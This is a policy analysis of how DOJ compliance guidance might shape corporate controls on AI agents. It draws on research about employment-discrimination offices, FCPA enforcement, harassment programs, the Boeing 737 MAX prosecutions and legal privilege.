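The published evidence on AI mostly shows professionals passing on advice, with much less on what companies then build. Some evidence suggests that companies respond to signals from prosecutors before they face charges. In Law360's *DOJ Envisions 'Full-Fledged Law Firm' To Combat Gov't Fraud*, white-collar experts reported more internal investigations since the Justice Department created a National Fraud Enforcement Division in 2026. But that concerns fraud in general, and lawyers who make such reports may also conduct the investigations.

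### Contracts and insurance

A company that rents its AI from another company can't answer all of the prosecutors' questions alone. To reconstruct its agent's actions, the pharmacy chain would need its model provider to keep certain records, or to give it the means to keep them. It would also want the provider to tell it when the model changes or something goes wrong. The chain would naturally seek these promises in its contract with the provider.

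Anti-bribery controls have spread from large companies to their business partners. Many large companies make suppliers and sales agents promise to obey bribery law, keep accurate books and allow audits, partly because prosecutors ask how a company manages its outside partners. A small supplier may therefore have to follow a version of the ECCP to keep its biggest customer, even if it has never heard of the guidance.

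AI contracts might develop differently because the supplier is often the stronger party. A bank spending $50 million a year on AI can negotiate over logs, but a chain of forty pharmacies will probably accept the provider's standard terms and may only be able to turn a retention setting on or off. Contracts should therefore spread the guidance fastest from large buyers to small AI vendors, and slowest from small buyers to the largest developers. This too is a prediction that has not been documented for AI, and the memo is too recent to have changed many contracts.

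Insurers can also make a recommended control a condition of coverage, even if no law requires it. Cyber insurers ask applicants whether they use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had misstated its use of this protection, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

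Insurers have started to respond to AI, though apparently not because of the Justice Department. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, which draws on frameworks such as NIST's. Other insurers would rather avoid the risk, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, has published optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check how a company controls its AI.

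Insurers generally don't cover criminal fines, which limits their stake in whether prosecutors charge a company, but they often pay for directors' legal defense and for settlements with shareholders. An insurer might therefore ask for minutes showing that the board discussed AI, for much the same reasons a shareholder's lawyer would. It is still uncertain whether insurers will copy the prosecutors' questions into their application forms.

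### Terms that others can read

When prosecutors settle with a company, they often attach a description of the compliance program it must build. Competitors' lawyers read these attachments closely because they show what the department demanded in a real case. According to Paul, Weiss, the March 2026 policy also requires prosecutors to explain the amount of cooperation credit.

A documented example for AI comes from a civil case. In November 2025 the Antitrust Division proposed a settlement with RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, train its models only on data at least twelve months old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Other makers of pricing software weren't parties to the case, but they could read the terms and compare them with their own products. An engineer can act on a twelve-month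 rule much more easily than on a question about whether the company has considered its antitrust risk.

Prosecutors don't appear to have published a criminal resolution with comparable terms for testing or containing an AI agent. The first one would probably influence engineers more than the ECCP or the December memo, since it would have to specify what one company must build. But a company anxious to avoid a trial would have negotiated those terms, so they might suit only that company's systems.

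## Did companies in other fields build what enforcers asked about?

The AI guidance is too new for anyone to have measured what companies built because of it, but companies have faced vague legal demands before. The best-studied case is US employment discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it didn't define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. It didn't require an equal opportunity office or a complaint procedure, yet many employers created both over the next twenty years, though this alone doesn't show that they reduced discrimination.

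### Equal opportunity offices

For *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 organizations about the structures they had created between 1964 and 1989. She recounted in *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (2004) that employers were slow to set up grievance procedures for discrimination in the first few years after the Civil Rights Act, then did so rapidly from the mid-1970s. They copied the government, with rules that looked like statutes, offices that looked like agencies and grievance procedures that looked like courts. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), she thought employers were most likely to have to work out compliance for themselves when a law was vague, regulated procedures and was weakly enforced.

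Her earlier study of 52 organizations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990), found that larger employers and those closest to government adopted grievance procedures sooner. *The Legalization of the Workplace* (Sutton, Dobbin and colleagues, 1994) followed nearly 300 employers and found a similar pattern for a practice that did not help employees, contract clauses saying that the employer could fire them without giving a reason.

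The most detailed numbers come from Dobbin and Sutton's *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998). They contacted 620 organizations with at least 50 employees in California, New Jersey and Virginia, and got usable histories for 1955 to 1985 from 279 of them. None had an equal opportunity office or officer before 1968, but 40% had one by 1985. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share with a personnel office doubled to 70%, and the share with a benefits office doubled to 35%. New federal laws on workplace safety (1970) and pensions (1974) had given employers more to keep track of.

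The table compares how fast employers created each kind of office with the rate before the relevant law. A figure of 4 means that an employer without the office was four times as likely to create one in a given year as before the law. The figures come from the paper's statistical model and apply to employers with no legal office and no employment lawyer on retainer, in industries such as banking and retail.

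| Office | From the new law to 1980 | 1981 to 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Equal opportunity | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Benefits | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Health and safety | 1.7 (unclear) | 5.3 |
| Labor relations | 0.7 (unclear) | 1.2 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the figure is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The other figures are also rough. For example, the 6.8 for equal opportunity offices could plausibly be anything from 2 to 21.

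Labor relations offices, which deal with unions, serve as a comparison. Congress passed no major law in this period that would have encouraged them, and they didn't generally become more common. That makes it less likely that the other offices spread simply because companies were growing more bureaucratic. Safety offices fit the argument less well, since the model shows no clear increase until the 1980s. However, many firms may have enlarged an existing safety office, which a count of new offices would miss.

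Employers kept creating the offices at about the same pace in the 1980s, even though President Reagan cut enforcement in all of these areas from 1981 and halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action by federal contractors. Dobbin and Sutton think this is because personnel managers had switched from defending the offices as protection against lawsuits to defending them as good management. Management journals recommended the offices for legal reasons in 1975 and for their efficiency by 1985.

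That explanation is plausible, but Reagan's cuts didn't stop employees from suing, so the legal threat shrank but remained. The paper also points out that it became harder over time to predict which employers would create offices, as one would expect if the offices had become routine. But the last period covers only five years and includes few new offices, so the analysis could easily have missed real differences between employers.

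The data have other limits. Employers with personnel offices were probably more likely to answer the survey, and respondents were recalling events from up to thirty years earlier. An equal opportunity office could also be very small. In Edelman's 1992 survey, the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees, while the average in public agencies was more than seven.

### How much was due to enforcement?

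Judging by the dates, a vague law was probably not enough by itself, although readers might infer otherwise from Edelman's emphasis on weak enforcement. In the 1960s the law was already vague, but sanctions were rare and employers were only modestly concerned. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a job test could be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, and in 1972 Congress let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission bring its own lawsuits. The number of Title VII suits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 a year by the end of the decade, and adoption rose sharply in the same years.

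The law's vagueness probably did more to determine what employers built. Employers had to guess what the law required, and guess again after each court decision, so they had a reason to employ someone permanently to keep track of it. They would have had less need to do so if the requirements had been clear. By the end of the 1970s a researcher had found 33 new antidiscrimination practices in wide use. Dobbin and Sutton contrast this with France, which told employers to reserve 3% of jobs for disabled people. Companies there were slower to develop their own internal employment rules. Dobbin and Sutton didn't test the comparison, and France differs from the United States in many other ways.

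Employers were also responding to a threat that their advisers had exaggerated. Articles in management journals repeatedly gave half a million dollars as a typical jury award to an employee fired in breach of an implied contract. Edelman and two colleagues found that the median was $93,750 in California and $100,000 in Michigan, the two states where the courts were most sympathetic to employees. Articles by managers, who stood to gain staff and budget from the threat, exaggerated more than articles by lawyers.

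### When courts accept the office as proof

In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims. If a supervisor's harassment hadn't led to something like a dismissal or demotion, the employer could avoid liability by showing that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. No statute required a complaint procedure, but the defense gave employers a strong reason to have one.

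In a chapter of *Metrics, Diversity, and Law* (Adediran and Nelson, 2018), Brent Nakamura and Edelman studied how closely judges examine such procedures. They read 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999 and another 164 from 2004, 2009 and 2014. They counted a judge as deferring if she treated an employer's policy or procedure as relevant evidence but ignored how well it worked, said its effectiveness didn't matter, or called it adequate despite strong signs that it wasn't. Deference rose slowly until about 1999 and then much faster. By 2014 it appeared in about 75% of district court cases and 49% of appeals court cases.

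The later sample has only about thirty district court opinions for each year, so the 75% could easily be off by fifteen points. A judge may also not discuss whether a procedure worked because nobody challenged it, and the chapter notes that employees' lawyers too rarely raise such challenges. Still, the increase is large, and *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2018) connects this deference to the advantage employers have in federal discrimination cases. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) makes a similar argument at length.

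Employers therefore had a second reason to create these procedures, which was that having one could help them win in court. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to give credit for a program that exists only on paper. This should make an ineffective AI policy worth less to a company than an ineffective harassment policy, but only if prosecutors are better than judges at recognizing ineffective programs. Many judges apparently didn't check whether complaint procedures worked, and those are much easier to understand than a monitoring program for AI agents.

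### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime to bribe foreign officials, but for more than twenty years the government seldom enforced it. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 5 enforcement actions by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2004 and 74 in 2010. In December 2008 the German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty to FCPA offenses and agreed to pay US authorities $800 million, far more than any company had previously paid in an FCPA case.

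By then Siemens had more than 500 full-time compliance staff. Walmart spent over $900 million investigating bribery in its foreign businesses and rebuilding its compliance program before settling for $282 million in 2019. These figures show how much a company will spend once prosecutors are investigating it. They don't show what the company's competitors did, and much of Walmart's spending went to the investigation.

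Good figures for companies in general are hard to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts compliance officers, but its category includes government inspectors and coroners. Much of the survey data on due diligence (background checks on agents and suppliers) comes from firms that sell those checks. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, scored the world's largest listed companies on how fully they publicly described their anti-bribery programs. The average was 68% for 105 companies in July 2012 and 70% for 124 companies in November 2014.

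Those dates are useful because they fall on either side of November 2012, when the Justice Department and the SEC published their first detailed guide to the FCPA, including the features of a good compliance program. Most of the largest companies were already describing fairly full programs by then, and the average hardly changed afterward. But the scores measure only what companies published, the two samples differ, and many of the companies weren't American. Some were surely also responding to a 2010 British law that made failing to prevent bribery a crime, with a defense for companies that had adequate procedures.

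Earlier and more general guidance included the Sentencing Guidelines, which had described an effective program since 1991, and the lists of required controls that prosecutors attached to settlements in the 2000s. But FCPA cases didn't become common until more than a decade after 1991, and there is little sign that companies had built large anti-bribery departments before then. Most likely, big penalties persuaded companies to spend money on compliance, and guidance and published settlements helped them decide how to spend it.

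Self-reporting comes closest to a test of guidance alone. In April 2016 the Justice Department began a pilot program that told companies how much leniency they could expect for reporting foreign bribery themselves. Rod Rosenstein, then Deputy Attorney General, said in November 2017 that the department received 30 voluntary disclosures in the program's first eighteen months, up from 18 in the previous eighteen. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The department also announced ten more FCPA prosecutors and three new FBI squads with the program, so companies deciding whether to report had to consider a greater risk of being caught as well as a better offer of leniency.

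FCPA enforcement has since been cut back in a way that resembles Reagan's cuts. President Trump paused it in February 2025, and Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, restarted it that June with narrower priorities. If companies now think of anti-bribery controls as ordinary good management, their compliance departments should have survived the pause largely intact. Nobody appears to have published a study like Dobbin and Sutton's testing whether they did.

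### Text messages

In March 2023, the Criminal Division added questions about business messages to the ECCP. These should be a good recent test, since they covered specific practices that many companies lacked. Prosecutors wanted to know which messaging apps employees could use for work, whether the company could retrieve messages from employees' own phones, and whether it disciplined people who broke its rules.

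Earlier SEC enforcement complicates this test. The SEC's rules require brokers to keep their business messages for at least three years. In December 2021 it fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million because employees had discussed work on WhatsApp and personal phones without keeping the messages. The firm had a policy against this, but supervisors responsible for enforcing it broke it themselves. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 more firms a total of $1.1 billion. Two years later it had fined more than 100 firms, for over $2 billion in all.

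Firms reacted before the ECCP questions came out. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had penalized some employees by as much as $1 million each. A bank that installed message-archiving software that spring had plenty of reason to do so without reading the ECCP.

The two approaches differ in what each agency had to prove. The SEC could fine a firm for missing messages without showing that any of them concealed a fraud. A prosecutor using the ECCP can count missing messages against a company only after finding evidence of some other crime. The consequences of ignoring the question are therefore much less certain for a maker of medical scanners, which has no general duty to keep its sales staff's texts.

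Companies like the scanner maker would be the real test of the 2023 questions, but there seems to be no good survey of them from before and after the questions were issued. Most companies don't publish their messaging policies, so researchers can't reconstruct any change from public filings. Law firms advised clients in every industry to review those policies, but it is unknown how many clients then paid for software to capture the messages.

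### Taking back executives' pay

The other main change in March 2023 concerned pay. Under the revised ECCP, prosecutors asked whether a company could withhold or recover bonuses from people involved in misconduct, and a three-year pilot program offered lower fines to companies that did so. A company that recovered $1 million from wrongdoers could generally keep it and pay $1 million less in fines.

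Few of the early cases involved large discounts. Albemarle, a chemical company that settled an FCPA case in September 2023, had withheld $763,453 in bonuses from 11 employees, and prosecutors took that amount off its penalty. The discount was less than 1% of the remaining penalty of about $98 million. The German software company SAP got a discount of $109,141 in January 2024, on a penalty of nearly $119 million. Discounts this small give a company little reason to recover a bonus from someone who paid bribes, though it may have other good reasons to do so.

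Clawback policies, which let a company take back pay, became nearly universal among listed companies because of a binding rule. The SEC rule, adopted in October 2022, required companies listed on US stock exchanges to have such a policy by December 2023 or risk losing their listing, and to file it with their annual reports. Nearly all of them had lawyers draft the policy within a few months.

The rule is narrower than the ECCP in one respect. It requires companies to recover executives' bonuses after correcting their accounts, even if nobody did anything wrong, but it doesn't cover misconduct that left the accounts accurate. Researchers could use the filed policies to count how many companies also covered misconduct in general, as prosecutors had suggested. They would need to compare that count with earlier years, because some companies had recovered pay over misconduct long before 2023.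 Wells Fargo did so in 2017 after employees had opened millions of bank accounts without customers' permission.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

In all of these fields, companies adopted compliance measures fastest when they faced penalties that others were already receiving. Employers saw thousands of discrimination suits, multinationals saw Siemens punished, and brokers saw competitors pay nine-figure fines. AI controls have no equivalent yet. Prosecutors had charged nobody over the AI break-ins by mid-October 2026, and no federal agency fines ordinary companies just for having no record of what an AI agent did. Companies already subject to record-keeping rules are an exception. A broker whose AI agent emails customers would presumably have to keep those emails as it keeps an employee's, so good agent records may well appear first in finance.

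The prosecutors' question about a human baseline is at least as vague as Title VII was. If the 1970s are a guide, companies will assign someone to work out what the questions mean, and will try many different controls before settling on a few.

Many professionals also have reasons to promote AI controls, but they are less able to build them alone. A personnel manager in 1975 could write a grievance procedure, appoint someone to hear complaints and have it running within weeks. A compliance officer at the pharmacy chain can write a policy on AI agents just as quickly, but she needs engineers to restrict the agents' permissions, save their logs and plant test violations. Those engineers report to someone else, who may want them to launch the next product instead.

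Companies will probably adopt AI policies, committees and registers of agents well before they adopt live monitoring that someone has tested, partly because the monitoring costs more. Just reading the alerts from the pharmacy chain's billing agent would take more people than the average corporate affirmative action office had. A survey that asked only whether companies had an "AI governance program" could find rapid adoption even while the more expensive controls remained rare.

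Some of those controls also make business sense, so companies might keep them if enforcement weakened. A developer has less business reason to strictly isolate a model while testing its hacking ability, because isolation slows the work and much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the companies whose systems the model might otherwise enter.

Even successful adoption can be slow. In Dobbin and Sutton's sample, it took 21 years after the Civil Rights Act passed for 40% of employers to have equal opportunity offices. If AI oversight spread at that rate from 2024, when questions about it were first added to the ECCP, it would reach the same share in 2045. Anti-bribery programs became common at the largest companies in well under a decade, but by then Siemens and others had paid hundreds of millions of dollars.

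## Did those programs reduce misconduct?

Companies that build compliance programs may still break the law as often as before. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that many programs exist largely for show. In fields from environmental law to health care, American law reduces liability for companies that can demonstrate an "effective" internal compliance structure. Reducing liability this way makes sense only if such structures prevent misconduct, and Krawiec found little evidence that they do.

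Her explanation is that courts and agencies know too little about how programs work. A judge can easily see that a company has a code of conduct and a hotline, but not whether they change what employees do. A company that mainly wants to limit its liability will therefore adopt only the code and the hotline. Prosecutors call the result a paper program and blame individual companies, but Krawiec thought such programs were to be expected when the law gives credit for things that are easy to display.

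At least one direct test supports her. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), by Marie McKendall and two colleagues, compared about a hundred large companies. Those with more of the features recommended in the Sentencing Guidelines did not have fewer workplace safety violations. But this could be true even if the programs worked, because the companies with the most dangerous workplaces may have adopted the most features.

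### Why it is hard to tell

Suppose the scanner maker's sales staff pay 100 bribes a year and the company finds 20. After the company starts checking expense claims properly, the staff pay only 70 bribes, but the company finds half of them, or 35. Bribery has fallen by 30%, even though the number of bribes the company finds has risen by 75%.

Companies also tend to strengthen their programs after a scandal, as Siemens did. A researcher who only compared companies' bribery records with the size of their compliance departments might wrongly conclude that larger departments cause more bribery.

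Much misconduct never appears in any public record. Chen and Soltes (2018), in *Why Compliance Programs Fail*, cite an estimate by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that almost half of all fraud cases are never publicly reported.

The better studies deal with these problems by following the same organizations over time, comparing them with similar organizations that did not adopt a program, and measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on what the organization chose to detect. Few studies do all three.

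### Factories and competition law

Some of the best evidence that self-policing can work comes from American factories. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to keep policing themselves. The agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which facilities kept their commitment.

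Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment to self-regulate when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least effective at the facilities that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

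In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same researchers found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities. That seems a fair reward, but withdrawing too much attention would remove one of the conditions that had made the commitments work.

Neither study was an experiment. A plant manager who reports a violation may already have decided to clean up, in which case the commitment is more a sign of her intentions than a cause of them. A regulator can still use such commitments to decide where to send inspectors, but pushing reluctant companies into making them may not have the same effect.

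Australia's competition regulator has encouraged, and sometimes forced, companies to set up compliance programs for competition and consumer law since 1991. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*. Most had implemented only part of what the regulator recommended, often half-heartedly, though businesses that had faced enforcement had generally done more.

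Parker and Nielsen used the same survey in *Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?* (2009) to look at results. Businesses with more formal systems tended to manage compliance somewhat better in practice, but managers' attention and resources also mattered. The evidence is modest because the businesses described their own conduct, and a manager who reports having a complaints system is unlikely to add that nobody uses it. A survey at one point in time also can't show whether the systems improved management or well-managed businesses were more likely to adopt them.

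### Harassment programs that backfired

By 1997, 75% of American companies had mandatory harassment training for all employees and 95% had grievance procedures for harassment, according to a 2020 Harvard Business Review article by Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev. In 1998, the Supreme Court made such measures part of a legal defense for employers.

Dobbin and Kalev tested these measures in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), using data on 805 companies over 32 years. They counted women in management. Women often quit after someone harasses them, so a program that reduces harassment should help a company keep its female managers and the women who might become managers. They did not count complaints, because a better complaint procedure should produce more of them.

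After companies introduced grievance procedures, the share of women in management tended to fall. It also fell after companies trained all employees in what behavior the law forbids. White women's share fell by more than 5% over the next few years, which would reduce 20 of every 100 management jobs to about 19. But when companies trained managers to notice trouble and step in, white women's share rose by more than 6%.

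Dobbin and Kalev explain the results for grievance procedures by arguing that the procedures provoke retaliation without satisfying the people who complain. Training for all employees treats men as suspects, which some of them resent, while manager training treats managers as people who can help. The effects also varied between groups of women and with how many women a company already had in management, so no single estimate applies to every workplace.

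Women may leave management for many reasons besides harassment, and a company may introduce a grievance procedure just as its problems are getting worse, which could make a harmless procedure look harmful. But that timing doesn't easily explain why manager training, which companies would presumably also introduce in response to problems, had the opposite result. The finding suggests that a weak compliance measure may do harm as well as waste money. Courts were giving employers credit for a procedure that may have driven out the people it was meant to protect.

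### Counting results instead of activity

Hui Chen, the first compliance expert hired by the Justice Department's Fraud Section, helped write the 2017 version of the ECCP. She and Eugene Soltes, a Harvard accounting professor, argue that companies can't tell whether their programs work because they measure the wrong things. A company might tell prosecutors that 95% of its employees have completed bribery training, but that doesn't show that anyone understood it, and the missing 5% could include the salespeople who deal with foreign ministries. Chen and Soltes would have companies measure whether each part of the program achieves its purpose. A company could test what employees know before and after bribery training, then check whether it finds fewer improper payments in the offices that had the training.

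In an interview with the Brunswick Group, Soltes compared judging a compliance program by its completion rates to judging his teaching by the percentage of final exams students handed in. He added that many employees spend only about a minute on their company's code of conduct.

Soltes later tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by making inquiries himself. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he reported that about one in five had some obstacle that would hinder a person trying to report misconduct. A prosecutor reading those companies' policies would have seen that they all had hotlines. The test was inexpensive, and any of the companies could have run it on itself.

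Executives can also misread a rise in hotline reports as a sign that conduct is getting worse. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large hotline provider and found that companies whose employees made markedly more reports went on to have about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and to pay about 20% less in settlements over three years. The hotlines may not have caused the difference, since employees may report more at companies that were already better run.

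### Where programs did some good

Compliance programs seem to have worked best where someone outside the company could check on them. Heavily inspected factories kept their commitments more often, and Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found something similar among companies in China. These companies were all certified to ISO management standards, but how closely they followed the standards depended partly on how much their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

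Programs also worked better when they reached people with the power to act. A manager who notices harassment can stop it right away, whereas a grievance procedure starts only if the victim takes the risk of complaining. Factories that started with bad records improved least.

These patterns come from a few studies of pollution, harassment and management standards, so they may not hold everywhere. But they would have given prosecutors reason to worry about Boeing in January 2021, when it had recently deceived its regulator and was building a compliance program under threat of prosecution, with no outside monitor.

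### Boeing

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to use tablets to retrain their 737 pilots for its new 737 MAX, because simulator training costs far more. The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what training pilots need. Boeing told that group that MCAS worked only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airliners don't normally make. Boeing later extended MCAS to almost the plane's whole range of speeds. It told a different FAA group about the change, but not the one that decides pilot training.

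In November 2016 the plane's chief technical pilot noticed the change in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", he wrote to a colleague. In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted that the two men then hid the change from the training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot. Two MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

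In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and deferred the case for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to run a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Prosecutors decided against a monitor, partly because the misconduct had not been widespread and because Boeing had improved its compliance program, according to JD Supra. Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer only eight months before. The company instead met prosecutors every quarter and sent them yearly reports that included its own test results, as Arnold & Porter's *The Boeing DPA Breach* (2024) describes.

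On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a panel in mid-flight that had sealed an unused exit. Fortune (2024) reported that, until then, the charge had seemed likely to be dropped permanently. Accident investigators later found that factory workers had removed the panel and put it back without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the removal.

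In May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. The reasons they later published mostly concern factory records rather than pilots or MCAS. Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, it uses those records to certify to the FAA that the plane is airworthy. Prosecutors thought Boeing's compliance program had not done enough to prevent false entries in the records.

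- Boeing's own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane. Senior executives still gave priority to moving planes through the factory. Compliance staff took no part in the assessments, so they never considered whether this work might also lead to false statements to the FAA.
- Workers who remove an installed part are supposed to record it. Boeing received numerous reports that they hadn't, and the FAA had acted against the company over removals many times since 2019.
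- Mechanics and inspectors stamp a record to confirm that they have finished a job properly. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping and responded with training and reminders, but it didn't do enough testing to find out whether they worked. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina. The employees involved didn't understand the stamping policy.

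The hundreds of stamping reports could partly be a good sign, since employees were willing to speak up. Boeing failed afterward by tracking how much training it gave but not what the training achieved. An AI developer could make the same mistakes by leaving its compliance staff out of containment decisions, or by responding to each monitoring lapse with another reminder to engineers.

These were the prosecutors' conclusions, and Boeing did not have to admit them. Prosecutors and Boeing then negotiated two more deals.

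| | January 2021 | July 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of deal | Deferred prosecution | Guilty plea | Non-prosecution |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6m | $243.6m | $243.6m |
| Paid to victims' families | $500m | For the judge to decide | $444.5m |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455m | $455m |
| Outside check | None | Monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
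| What happened | Prosecutors declared a breach | The judge rejected it | The judge dismissed the charge |

Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected Boeing's guilty plea in December 2024. In his *Order* (2024), he objected that a diversity clause might let race influence the choice of monitor, that the deal gave the court too little say over the monitor, and that Boeing could ignore the monitor's recommendations without violating its probation. He wrote that after three years of government oversight, "the Government's attempt to ensure compliance has failed."

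Under the non-prosecution agreement of May 2025, prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charge against Boeing, which he did that November with obvious reluctance. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he pointed out that prosecutors had recently insisted on an independent monitor because Boeing could not fix its own culture, and now trusted the company to choose its own consultant. He thought the agreement failed to protect the flying public, but the law didn't let him refuse a dismissal merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

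Some of the victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing has therefore avoided a conviction, though it must comply with the agreement until at least May 2027 unless prosecutors end it early.

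### Could prosecutors tell?

After the accident prompted them to look, prosecutors described the weaknesses of Boeing's program in convincing detail. During three years of quarterly meetings, they had apparently not considered those weaknesses serious enough to act on. The government already had some of the evidence, because the FAA had been pressing Boeing about removed parts since before the 2021 agreement.

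The prosecutors knew about compliance. Chen left the Fraud Section in 2017, and the next year the Criminal Division decided to rely on broader hiring and training instead of a single expert. By 2024 Glenn Leon, a former chief compliance officer of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, was running the section. But someone can know compliance programs well without knowing how assembling an aircraft out of order affects it. When the department looked for a monitor in 2024, its minimum requirements were experience with monitoring or compliance programs and expertise in fraud law, according to Legal Dive.

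Boeing argued that the monitor should stick to fraud and not interfere with the work of the FAA, which had the engineering knowledge. But much of the trouble involved both fraud and engineering. A false stamp on a factory record, for example, is a manufacturing problem that can also become a false statement to the government. Someone who understood only manufacturing or only fraud could easily leave it to the other side.

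Prosecutors also could learn little from years without a serious, visible failure. Suppose a company with a good program has a 5% chance of such a failure each year, and a company with a bad program has a 15% chance. The good company has about an 86% chance of going three years without a failure, and the bad one has about a 61% chance. If a prosecutor initially thought a company was equally likely to have a good or bad program, three years without a failure should make her only about 58% confident that the program is good. To tell the two apart more reliably, she would need to look at smaller, more frequent events, such as how often an inspector finds a stamp on an unfinished job.

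Prosecutors' reversal on the monitor is harder to assess. In the 2025 agreement, they credited Boeing with "meaningful improvements" and noted that the FAA had promised to continue its closer supervision. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that the supervision may well help. But a new administration had taken office, and in the same month as the agreement, the Criminal Division told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly. Outsiders, including companies trying to learn what prosecutors consider effective, can't tell how much of the decision reflected Boeing's program and how much reflected the new policy.

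Prosecutors depend heavily on what companies and their consultants tell them, so it matters who chooses the people checking those claims. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this experimentally at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far more honest, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

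Boeing chooses and pays its consultant, much as the Gujarat plants usually chose and paid their auditors, but the consultant must also report to prosecutors. Prosecutors would have much better grounds for deciding whether Boeing's program works if they chose the consultant and had engineers recheck a random sample of the findings.

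## Could the guidance discourage testing and record keeping?

If engineers rechecked Boeing's records, prosecutors would learn more about its program, but anyone suing Boeing could ask for the same findings. Any company that looks for problems takes this risk, and in Arlen and Kraakman's model, looking can cost a company more in penalties than it saves. Companies might therefore respond to questions about AI records by creating fewer records.

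A company can avoid leaving evidence by not running a test, but then nobody learns about any fault the test would have found. It can run the test without writing down the result, in which case its engineers know about the fault but their successors may not. It can also delete its logs early, but then it may never find out why something went wrong. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that fear of lawsuits mostly affects what companies write down.

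### What a lawyer can keep confidential

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Prosecutors can also subpoena documents. Attorney-client privilege is an exception to both, protecting confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect.

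Suppose the pharmacy chain's lawyer hires an engineer to explain the billing agent's logs so she can advise the chain on whether it owes insurers money. The engineer's memo to her is probably privileged, but the logs aren't, because privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. The chain can lose the privilege by showing the memo to outsiders.

A routine test before launch is much harder to protect, since it is an ordinary part of running the business and no lawsuit is expected. After a 2015 data breach, the health insurer Premera argued that its technology audits from the two previous years were privileged. The court disagreed, even though lawyers had supervised the audits.

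### Reports that nobody wrote

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to data breaches. None of the 23 breach lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

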